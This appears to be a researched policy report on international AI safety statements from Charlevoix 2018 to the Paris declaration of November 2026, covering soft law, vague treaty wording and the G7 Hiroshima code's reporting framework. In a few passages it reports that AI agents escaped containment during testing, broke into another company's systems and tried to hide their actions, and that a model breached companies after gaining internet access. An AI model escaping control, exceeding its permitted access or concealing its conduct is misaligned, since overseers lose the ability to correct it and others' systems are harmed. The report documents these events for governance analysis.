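# International statements on AI safety standards and their practical effect

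## What these statements are and how they could change anything

International statements on AI safety are texts in which governments, sometimes together with companies, promise or urge common ways of testing, reporting on and controlling advanced artificial intelligence. Heads of government began issuing them in 2018, when the G7 group of large industrial democracies met in Charlevoix, Canada. Since 2023, many have dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Almost none are legally binding, so a government can sign one and do nothing without breaking a treaty or having to answer to a court. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether signing changes what governments and AI developers do.

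### The bodies that issue them

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The French foreign ministry describes it as a group with "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members" (*France's action in the G7*, 2025). The country holding that year's presidency hosts the summit, convenes the ministers and pays for the work. The leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts before the leaders adopt them by consensus.

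The G20 works in much the same way but has a wider membership of nineteen countries, including China, India and Russia, plus the European Union and the African Union. Hosts of both groups have traditionally had the job of bringing members to consensus, according to the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks the summits. Members can still stay away, as the United States did from the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted only five AI commitments among the 195 made at that summit.

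The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has nearly forty members, most of them wealthy, and a permanent staff, which is why the G7 tends to give it the follow-up work. Its members normally decide by mutual agreement, and most of the texts they adopt on AI are recommendations. One exception to unanimity is the OECD's anti-bribery body, which approves its assessments of countries by "consensus minus one", as a former OECD chief of staff explains in IPS Journal, so a country cannot veto a bad report about itself.

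Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, and each of its 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but it has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and its mandate is peace and security. The same writer in IPS Journal complains that this mandate kept the social and economic effects of AI out of the Council's September 2026 meeting on AI. Many members also said at the meeting that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

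The AI summits have no members. They began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. Each host draws up the guest list, and company executives attend alongside ministers. A country that dislikes the final text can decline to sign it, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in February 2025.

### Soft law, and who stands behind a text

Lawyers call a promise of this kind soft law, meaning a rule or undertaking between states that carries little or no legal obligation. How hard or soft a text is depends on how strongly it obliges states, how precisely it describes the required conduct, and whether a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, has the power to interpret and apply it. These features vary independently, so a non-binding text can be detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance, and a binding one can be too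 vague to break.

States have good reasons to choose non-binding statements. These are quicker to agree on and require states to give up less sovereignty, and governments and companies can sign them together. They also leave room to change course, which is especially important for AI because nobody knows which tests will matter in two years. A less flattering explanation for the choice is that governments sign what they already intended to do, and a non-binding statement commits them to nothing further.

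A binding order looks quite different. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of them. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update recounts in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

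How much a soft text matters depends a good deal on who agreed to it. A leaders' statement has the agreement of every head of government at a summit. The G7's Évian summit in June 2026 produced nine, "all unanimous", as Macron (2026), in *G7*, told reporters when he closed the meeting as host. None was mainly about AI, but the *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asks finance ministers, central bank governors and a group of cyber experts to do further work on frontier models. Macron also told the reporters that the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for those models. The growth statement does not include this agreement, so readers have to rely on his account of it.

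A chair's statement is the host's written account, and it does not bind the other participants to its wording. Countries attending the Bletchley summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration, but the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a statement by Britain alone "in their capacity as Chair". The roundtable notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) come with a warning that they are not British government policy.

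A chair's statement can matter more than its label suggests, though. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), formally a chair's statement from the same summit, lists ten countries and the European Union, along with the main AI developers, and sets out what "the governments will plan to" do. Six months later the same ten countries and the EU built on it in a text they did agree, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which acknowledges it in the opening lines.

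An open call collects the names of supporters. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched one in September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published with 22 endorsers and an invitation to leaders of other countries to join. The endorsers are individual office-holders (Finland's president and prime minister both appear), and nobody had to win over a reluctant government before publishing it. Organisers can therefore ask for more, but the governments whose agreement matters most may be missing. Neither the United States nor China signed this call. Other calls include people outside government. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) covers a petition from more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and industry experts seeking an international agreement on "red lines"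 for AI by the end of 2026.

These are hard to tell apart by their titles. The G7 Research Group's *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit* lists "statements", "declarations" and "calls" issued by the leaders at Évian, who adopted all of them in the same way.

### Three things called a standard

Nearly all of these texts promise "standards", but the word's meaning shifts. The Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) after nine states and nine companies signed it in Paris that November. Within a couple of pages, the declaration refers to "rigorous evaluation standards", "common technical standards" to support a shared framework, and safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which need not be the same thing.

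A standard may be a principle, a technical standard, or a release norm. A principle is a general statement of what people ought to do. A technical standard is a detailed specification adopted by a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A release norm is a shared expectation about what a developer must do before releasing a model. The examples below, which are invented for illustration, show the demand "test models before release" in each form.

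| Form | The demand, written that way | What would count as breaking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | Developers should assess the risks of a new model before releasing it. | Almost nothing short of no assessment at all |
| Technical standard | To measure a model's ability to attack software, run task set A with the safeguards off, allow at least N attempts per task, and report the success rate with its margin of error. | Running a different procedure, or keeping no record of it |
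| Release norm | No developer releases a model above capability threshold T until an independent evaluator has tested it and the safeguards for T are in place. | Releasing the model without the test or the safeguards |

A company can satisfy one row without satisfying the others. If it runs a few benchmarks just before a launch, it has honoured the principle, but it may have followed no technical standard and has certainly not let the results decide anything. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes safety standards that list conducting risk assessments before deployment separately from using them to inform the decision to deploy.

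At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed in principle that risks should be "rigorously assessed before and after" deployment, but left governments to develop shared technical standards "in due course". Companies have come closest to a release norm. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish protocols for evaluating and mitigating severe risks.

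The September 2026 call is harder to classify, but it is a principle that companies should adopt a release norm. Its endorsers ask companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing". That wording sounds like law, but the protocols would be the companies' own. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the call neither creates a mandatory testing regime nor specifies the thresholds that would trigger intervention.

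A finished technical standard can define how to run a test and what evidence to keep, but it cannot settle who must comply, who inspects or what the penalty is. According to Biometric Update, those decisions are up to governments.

### From text to conduct

If an international statement changes anything, it usually does so through several steps. Leaders agree on a text that sets up or instructs a follow-up body, such as a working group of officials or a government testing institute. That body collects reports or runs tests. Its findings, or the mere fact that it is asking, influence a company's own rules or national law, and then someone behaves differently. For example, a developer might delay a release or let outside testers in. At the 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima, leaders started this process by telling their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which led to a code of conduct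 for developers. The process can stop at any step and still produce many documents, so the number of documents is weak evidence by itself that a statement had any practical effect.

There are four ways in which a statement could push things along.

A statement can give officials a mandate. Civil servants need authority to spend time and money on a subject, especially in a group with no staff of its own. At their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders told ministers to produce a work plan on AI and energy "before the end of this year". By Kirton's account, ministers meeting in Toronto at the end of October produced one with 21 commitments. The subject was energy rather than safety, but the instruction was specific and had a deadline. By comparison, the G7 leaders at Évian asked their cyber experts to share more information on frontier models "as appropriate" and set no deadline.

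An international statement can give states a common template. Drafting rules from nothing is slow, so governments may copy wording that many others have already approved. If they do, the same definitions, thresholds or reporting forms should appear in different countries' rules. So far the resemblance is loose. Biometric Update reports that Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared the preventive rules taking shape in the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia and found that they differ in scope, legal force and enforcement.

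A statement can make doing nothing more damaging to a signatory's reputation, because journalists and campaigners can check a public list of signatories against what each has done. After Seoul, METR could compare the twenty companies that had made the commitment, including four that joined later, with the twelve that had published a policy at the time of its count. This works only if the promise is precise enough for people to tell when it has been broken. It may also discourage companies that expect to fall short from signing, since the embarrassment falls mostly on those that signed.

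A joint statement can also reassure states or companies that others will act too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* covers a statement signed by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, among others. Its central point is that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Whether a statement can relieve that pressure depends on the payoffs. Suppose two developers each choose whether to test thoroughly or skip testing. Testing lowers a developer's payoff by *c*, both gain *s* if both test, and a developer that skips while its rival tests gains *a*. A developer that tests alone loses *c*, so neither wants to go first. If *s* − *c* is greater than *a*, each would rather test provided the other does, and a believable joint statement may be all they need. If *a* is greater, each does better by skipping,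 whatever the other promises, and only inspection or penalties will help. People who disagree about the value of these statements often disagree, at least implicitly, about which case AI development resembles. A statement must also be believable. Biometric Update describes a proposal for a UN convention by Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who named distrust between countries as the obstacle.

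### What would count as an effect

A statement has had an effect only if conduct changed, the statement caused the change, and the change would not have happened anyway.

The last two sound alike but need different evidence. If a ministry's internal memo cites a summit text as the reason for a new reporting rule, that is good evidence that the text was a cause. But if the national parliament was about to impose the same rule anyway, the text made no difference to the outcome, except perhaps to bring it forward by a few months. Estimating the counterfactual (what would have happened without the statement) requires a comparison with earlier plans, or with similar countries and companies that did not sign.

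Such comparisons can easily mislead because signing is voluntary, and those most willing to sign are often already doing what they are signing up to. METR dates the first company safety protocols to September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the Seoul commitments cannot be why companies that already had a protocol published one, although they might have led to later revisions. Companies that published only after Seoul are better candidates for showing an effect. Kirton finds high rates of compliance with G7 commitments on AI and concludes that "what G7 leaders promise together at their summits, their governments then do back home". That may well be true, and it meets the first condition, but it does not show that the promises caused the action, because governments may have promised what they already planned to do.

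A statement and a change in developers' practices can also share a cause. During a test in July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped containment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The leaders behind the September call cited incidents of this kind as a reason for issuing it, but the same events also gave developers good reason to tighten their testing. If a developer did so that October, the timing alone would not show whether the call had contributed.

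## What governments have promised, from Charlevoix in 2018 to Paris in 2026

G7 leaders made their first commitments on AI in June 2018, when they adopted the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence. The appendix to Kirton's 2025 paper lists them. The list opens with "commit to", but its first item begins "Endeavour to promote human-centric AI", so on that point the leaders committed only to trying. Much of the rest concerns privacy, job training and the place of women in the field. Where companies appear, the leaders mostly promise to encourage them. For instance, they would encourage work on digital security through "voluntary codes of conduct, standards or guidelines", a description that also fits what the G7 produced for AI five years later.

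The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, as a recommendation. Five principles are for anyone who builds or runs AI systems, and one of these covers robustness, security and safety. Five further recommendations are for governments, on matters such as research and skills. A month later, G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from them, which added the support of China and Russia. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles apply to every kind of AI and include no test of whether a developer has met them.

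The G7 made few AI commitments over the next four years. Kirton finds one at Biarritz in 2019, to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", one at Cornwall in 2021, and none in 2020 or 2022.

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. IAPP's *G7 commits devising global AI standards* quotes their admission that the governance of AI had "not necessarily kept pace" with the technology. They made only six AI commitments, most of them as loose as the earlier ones. For example, they supported "multi-stakeholder approaches to the development of standards for AI", as long as these respected binding law. But one commitment tasked ministers with setting up the Hiroshima AI Process, through a G7 working group, for discussions on generative AI "by the end of this year". It gave named people a task and a deadline, which very few of the later texts do.

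The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, giving it the widest support of any text devoted to frontier models. They accepted that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and that their developers have a particularly strong responsibility for their safety. In response, they resolved to support shared research and to meet again.

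The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two government texts, alongside the companies' own pledges. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration calling for cooperation on "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity", so safety was now one of three subjects. A more specific ministerial statement was joined by 27 countries and the EU, but not China. Its signatories undertook to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Their examples included meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and an ability to evade human oversight. This is the closest that governments as a group have come to the release norm described earlier, but the French summit's closing statement contained no thresholds.

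### From risk to adoption

That closing statement, issued in Paris in February 2025, was about "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and Planet". Kirton counts 62 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but their own priorities were access to AI, sustainability and jobs. The summits' names shifted in the same way, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026.

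The G7 took a similar direction at Kananaskis in June 2025, where its leaders issued a "Statement on AI for Prosperity". They launched a competition to bring AI into government offices, a network of officials to run it, and a roadmap for small businesses. Their promise on the G7's own code for advanced AI developers was to "raise awareness" of the form companies use to report on it.

*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025), by two analysts at RAND Europe, describes this as part of a wider retreat. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the EU had withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI. Shamir and Khullar argue that faster progress made governments keener to compete for the gains. They also list what the G7 could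 have agreed without anyone giving up a competitive advantage, including joint research on evaluating models, coordinated disclosure by companies and shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks. Some of these proposals returned to the G7's agenda sixteen months later, after the agents' escape.

Kirton counted 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix, 6 at Hiroshima, 25 at Apulia in Italy in 2024 and 70 at Kananaskis. The Kananaskis total includes 22 commitments on quantum technology, 21 of them in a separate statement and one in the chair's summary. The other 48 are on AI, nearly double Apulia's total, with 47 in the AI statement and one in the chair's summary. By his reading, 21 of the 24 Charlevoix commitments dealt with risks, while only 8 of the 47 in the Kananaskis AI statement recognised any.

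These numbers are only a rough guide, because what counts as one promise varies. At Charlevoix, a single promise to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals counts as three. A plan on AI at work and a "brand" to identify organisations that apply the Hiroshima code each count twice in Apulia's 25, because the leaders mentioned them in two places. Some of the promises are also weakly worded. One of Hiroshima's six opens with "We recognize the need", and one from Kananaskis, "We expect to encourage a focus in our initiatives", would be hard to break.

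Only three of the 24 promises at Charlevoix fall outside the risk-related category, so the other 21 must include several on training, hiring or market access. Without those, the risk-related share at Charlevoix drops to roughly half. That is still about three times the Kananaskis share, so a stricter count still shows a shift from risk to adoption. The totals don't measure how much each commitment mattered. One of Hiroshima's six commitments produced a code of conduct for developers, and none of the 48 at Kananaskis did as much for frontier safety.

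### May and June 2026

The G7's vocabulary had also changed by the spring of 2026. Its leaders called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI at Apulia, and for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI at Kananaskis. The digital ministers repeated the Kananaskis wording in the G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), agreed in Paris on 29 May. The declaration's section on AI's dangers is headed "Promoting Secure AI" and does not contain the words "safe" or "safety". The UK government's web page for the text, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), nonetheless lists "AI safety" first among its subjects.

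The ministers recognised that AI systems carry "certain risks" from design flaws and weak cybersecurity, and that malicious actors might use them for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks, and commended the revised reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. Their only new step was to say they "will initiate discussions" on making different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare, with the International Network of AI institutes and the OECD taking part. They set no date for finishing these discussions.

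The US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models shortly before the G7 leaders met at Évian in mid-June. Company executives joined the summit's final session. Only one earlier G7 summit, at Deauville in 2011, had given executives a formal session of this kind, according to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026). The executives brought an offer on AI standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the leaders to accept it, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

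Little of this appears in the nine summit documents. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) counts 182 commitments in them, with the most on critical minerals (35) and development partnerships (33). The passage on frontier models is one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*. In it, the leaders only ask finance officials to "further discuss" opportunities and risks and "encourage further dialogue" between cybersecurity agencies.

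In their Évian call on a safer digital space for minors, the G7 leaders observe that scientific knowledge and policymaking "benefits from" the sharing of data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" in methods for assessing AI models. The sentence is about research on children's welfare and ends by giving the purpose, "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, written for the G7 Research Group, reports that the leaders "unanimously agreed" to these measures, but stops the quotation just before that final clause, which makes it sound like a promise on frontier safety.

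All the leaders adopted the sentence, so "unanimously" is right, but the sentence describes what helps research. The promise that follows it is to "work together with relevant stakeholders" in support of such studies. Unlike the paragraph on frontier models, the call to protect minors includes a date. The leaders asked ministers to assess progress on protecting children by the end of 2026.

### After the summer's incidents

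In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They cooperated, left notes for one another and tried to hide what they had done, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had breached three companies during testing, after a configuration error gave it internet access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. A series of texts and meetings on frontier AI followed within two months.

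Not all governments had been heading that way. On 1 September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan (2026), *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Two days later the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) that ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, had agreed a text. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes it as a set of principles for speeding up innovation, investment and growth. The meeting came after the Hugging Face break-in, so the incidents did not change the direction of every forum.

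The Finnish and Norwegian leaders launched their "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing and want independent evaluators to have enough access to judge a model's risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to explore a new institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The 22 signatories include the leaders of Canada, Germany, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The Hindustan Times points out that Britain, France, the United States and China were missing. The signatories explicitly gave serious incidents as a reason for the call.

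The UN Security Council met on AI two days later. Later signatories have cited the meeting but no text from it.

The G7 returned to the subject twice in October. Its finance ministers and central bank governors, meeting in Bangkok, agreed to run tabletop exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an AI-driven cyber attack. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* quotes the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, as saying deputies had already been discussing the idea. According to a Japanese official, the results will go into revised manuals. The Évian leaders had asked these ministries only to "further discuss" frontier AI. The exercises may have come from that request, which would be a respectable result for such soft wording, though Katayama did not attribute them to it.

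The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that they agreed to strengthen cooperation and to "consider" common methods of assessing risk. However, the meeting produced a chair's statement, so only France, as chair, has endorsed the wording. *G7 Digital Ministers' Meeting Issues Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety*, by the Japanese editor Akinai (2026), gives a more detailed account based on the Japanese government's translation. Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, explicitly including the period before release, and saw a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information on risks and incidents. They could consider several options for strengthening coordination, including a dedicated high-level group.

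Nobody has decided to create that group, which would have to connect four existing G7 channels in the digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy tracks.

Akinai also reports that the Japanese government presented the October meeting as a follow-up to the May declaration and Évian, so it might well have taken place without any break-in. The change in wording is better evidence that the summer mattered. In May the ministers had traced AI's own risks to "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The October statement keeps the structure of that passage, with cybersecurity first and malicious use second, but replaces "design flaws" with unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Such behaviour had occurred in July. Other events, including Amodei's warning, could also have contributed, and the Bletchley signatories had already worried about control in 2023, but in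 the G7's digital track the change came in the five months between May and October.

The Paris declaration of 9 November goes furthest. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository of testing material. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The reference to internal use matters because July's agents escaped during a test of models not yet on sale.

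The declaration changed while people were signing it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last updated on the evening of the 9th, lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society signatories, including LawZero, the organisation of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The copy that the Dutch government posted the next morning adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, drops the Japanese company Sakana AI and lists no civil-society names. Both versions call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the later one adds "verification", which makes the text slightly stronger. Neither government explains the changes, and the changes alone don't show that there was a negotiation.

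Four of the seven G7 countries signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Germany and the European Commission are not on the list, although their leaders had backed the September call. Among companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, and Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not.

G7 foreign ministers, meeting in Paris on the same two days, issued their own joint declaration, which all seven countries and the EU agreed to. Haberler's *G7 foreign ministers in Paris underline security in AI governance* (2026), a Turkish report, summarises its passage on advanced models. The ministers warn that hostile actors could use the technology for cyber attacks and crime, and they stress security in its governance. The United States therefore endorsed a warning about misuse while staying off a list of commitments on testing.

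Less than a week later, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI.) The declaration concerns the supply chains behind AI. Its signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, and to protect ports, energy and computer networks. Britain and Japan signed both this and the Paris declaration. Both texts use the word "secure", but VOA's account of the American one includes nothing about how developers test their models.

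G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Cotidianul's *The US is not inviting the heads of the IMF and the World Bank* (2026), a Romanian report. The last round of talks on the declaration is on 11 and 12 December, and the open dispute is over trade rules, according to Oskolkova's *The US wants to legitimise Trump's tariff wars at the G20 summit* (2026), written for a Russian agency. The American hosts have cut sixteen working groups to four tracks. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists deregulation in the first pillar of the agenda and AI in the third, under innovation.

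### The texts side by side

The table lists the main texts. "Asked to act" means whoever would have to act to carry out the text, and quotation marks show the signatories' own words.

| Text | Who signed | Asked to act | Strongest verb | Threshold or deadline | Follow-up body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charlevoix, June 2018 | G7 leaders | Governments; industry, by encouragement | "commit to: Endeavour" | None | None |
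| OECD AI Principles, 2019, revised 2024 | OECD members and other adherents | Governments and everyone who builds or runs AI | Recommend | None | Existing OECD committee |
| Hiroshima, May 2023 | G7 leaders | Their ministers | "task" | End of 2023 | New working group |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Governments and frontier developers | Resolve | None | Further summits |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Governments, with companies and researchers | Undertake to identify | Severe-risk thresholds, proposals due before the French summit | Existing AI institutes |
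| Paris summit, February 2025 | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union | Governments, with companies and researchers | Affirm | None | A platform for public-interest AI |
| Kananaskis, June 2025 | G7 leaders | Ministers; support for small firms | "commit to" | Energy work plan by the end of 2025 | G7 AI Network, for use of AI in government |
| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | Ministers | Governments, AI institutes, the OECD | "will initiate discussions" | None | None new |
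| Évian growth statement, June 2026 | G7 leaders | Finance ministries, central banks, cyber experts | "ask" | None | None new |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 22 individual leaders | Companies, governments, UN members | Call on | Wants thresholds, sets none | UN institution, to explore |
| G7 chair's statement, October 2026 | France, as chair | G7 members; developers, voluntarily | Were able to consider | None | High-level group, as an option |
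| Paris declaration, November 2026 | 9 states, 9 companies | Governments and the companies themselves | "commit" | None | Existing International Network |

The verbs in the fourth column soften within each text, depending on who has to act and how much the leaders would have to give up. Leaders "commit" to things their own officials can do, such as holding a meeting or writing a plan. They "encourage" others to act, and they "explore" new institutions that would have some power over them. The verbs don't soften steadily over the years, since "explore" was already in use at Biarritz in 2019 and "commit" was back in November 2026.

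The commitments in the two-page Paris declaration vary widely in strength. Developers "commit" to disclosure, which the larger ones already practise to some degree. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under the second qualifier, a company that has never allowed outside testing could argue that it is keeping its word. Developers "acknowledge the risk" of safeguards being stripped from openly released models. On incident reporting between governments and companies, everyone recognises the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

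In the firmest sentence, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those that national authorities have established or recognised. Where a country's authorities have not established or recognised any, the commitment requires nothing.

The last two columns are the emptiest. Across more than eight years, only three of these twelve texts set a date for anything. Only the Seoul ministers' statement tied its date to capability thresholds, and the Paris summit ended without them.

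### Why the wording comes out vague

Because the G7 works by consensus, each government can veto any phrase, and the sherpas have to find words that every leader can defend at home. A member that dislikes a sentence seldom needs to block it, because it can ask for a weaker verb or a qualifier. The host usually has a reason to agree, since it wants a text by the last day. After several drafts, the remaining sentence is roughly what the most reluctant member would have written.

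Diplomats use square brackets in drafts to mark wording that somebody has not yet accepted. The copy of the May 2026 ministerial declaration on the G7 Research Group's site has two closing brackets with no opening ones. Both are in the passage on AI's demand for energy, one of them right after the words "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable". They could be a typing slip. But Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the declaration came after months of negotiation and that ministers "only nodded" to energy, so the brackets may be left over from a disagreement about that passage.

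Negotiators have other ways to get around an objection. They can change the subject of the sentence, so that "interested G7 members" plan something (Kananaskis) or the French presidency alone will start discussions on a scientific initiative about children online (May 2026). They can replace a promise with an observation, as the Évian leaders did when they wrote that research "benefits from" common standards. They can add "in accordance with national circumstances". The host can also keep the point but make it only in its own name. According to Akinai, the French presidency did this in the October statement when it recognised that frontier models cross borders and that their risks are essentially global. Three weeks later nine states signed almost the same sentence in the Paris declaration, which did not need American consent.

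The argument for accepting vague texts is that they keep reluctant states in the talks. A government that has signed something sends officials to the next meeting, hears what others have learned about a model, and finds it somewhat awkward to deny later that a problem exists. The mandate can become more specific once people trust each other or events make it necessary. On this view, Hiroshima is the example to follow, because a loosely worded instruction to discuss generative AI led to a code within months. The Kananaskis text said little about safety, but President Trump was "fully on board", as Kirton puts it, only four months after his government had refused the Paris statement. And because the G7 digital ministers were still talking in October, they could take up the loss of control.

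Vague wording can also lose signatories. In February 2025 the British government said it had not signed the Paris statement partly because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions of national security. Britain then signed the November declaration, which is much more specific. The Bletchley declaration explicitly named catastrophic harm, and the United States and China still signed it, which suggests that the political circumstances at the time may matter more than the wording.

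People also quote vague wording as though it were firm. Bitter, a specialist, did this by mistake with the Évian sentence, and a minister could do it deliberately, announcing a common standard that no government has agreed to apply.

Whether the trade is worth making depends, I would have thought for most readers, on what the reluctant government does after it has signed.

If a finance ministry signs a statement, then runs the Bangkok exercises and rewrites its manuals, its signature has had some practical effect, even if the text only used the word "discuss". Cotidianul reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did not travel to Bangkok, citing commitments at home. Whether American officials take part in the exercises will help show if the statement has a practical effect in the United States.

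## The G7 code of conduct and the reports companies file under it

The instruction on AI that G7 leaders gave their ministers at Hiroshima in May 2023 has led to more than most of what the leaders have written on the subject. They asked the ministers to cooperate with the OECD and suggested five topics: governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation from abroad, and responsible use. They did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

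By October, officials had produced two documents, the Hiroshima Process guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Each has eleven points. The principles set the direction and the code lists the actions, according to the *Guide to Joining the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In December the G7's digital ministers adopted both as a single package, which the leaders then endorsed.

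| | What developers should do | Bearing on testing and release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Take appropriate measures to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before deployment | Direct: testing before release |
| 2 | Find and fix vulnerabilities, and where necessary incidents and patterns of misuse, after deployment | Direct: monitoring after release |
| 3 | Publish a system's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses | Direct: what to disclose about a released system |
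| 4 | Share information and report incidents across industry, government, civil society and academia | Indirect: others could learn from a failed test |
| 5 | Write, apply and disclose policies for managing risk | Indirect: a policy could set conditions for release |
| 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Indirect: guards unreleased models |
| 7 | Use watermarks or similar tools to identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible | None |
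| 8 | Prioritise research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks | Indirect: better tests |
| 9 | Prioritise AI that addresses problems such as climate change, health and education | None |
| 10 | Help develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate | Indirect: common test methods |
| 11 | Control the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

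Only the first action covers testing before release, and it leaves each developer to decide which measures are "appropriate". None of the eleven actions sets a level of risk at which a developer should hold a model back. In the terms used earlier, the code is a list of principles, and the tenth action is a promise to help write technical standards later.

### From the code to a questionnaire

The G7's digital ministers considered whether organisations were following the code when they met in Trento in March 2024, under the Italian presidency. Their working group asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code's "voluntary application", according to the presidency's summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it between July and September 2024 with twenty organisations from ten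 countries, including developers, start-ups, universities and AI auditing firms. Officials then set out to shorten the questionnaire and compare it with other reporting schemes, so that companies would not have to report the same information twice.

The OECD launched the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025, to coincide with the Paris summit. It had 39 questions in seven sections, on identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.

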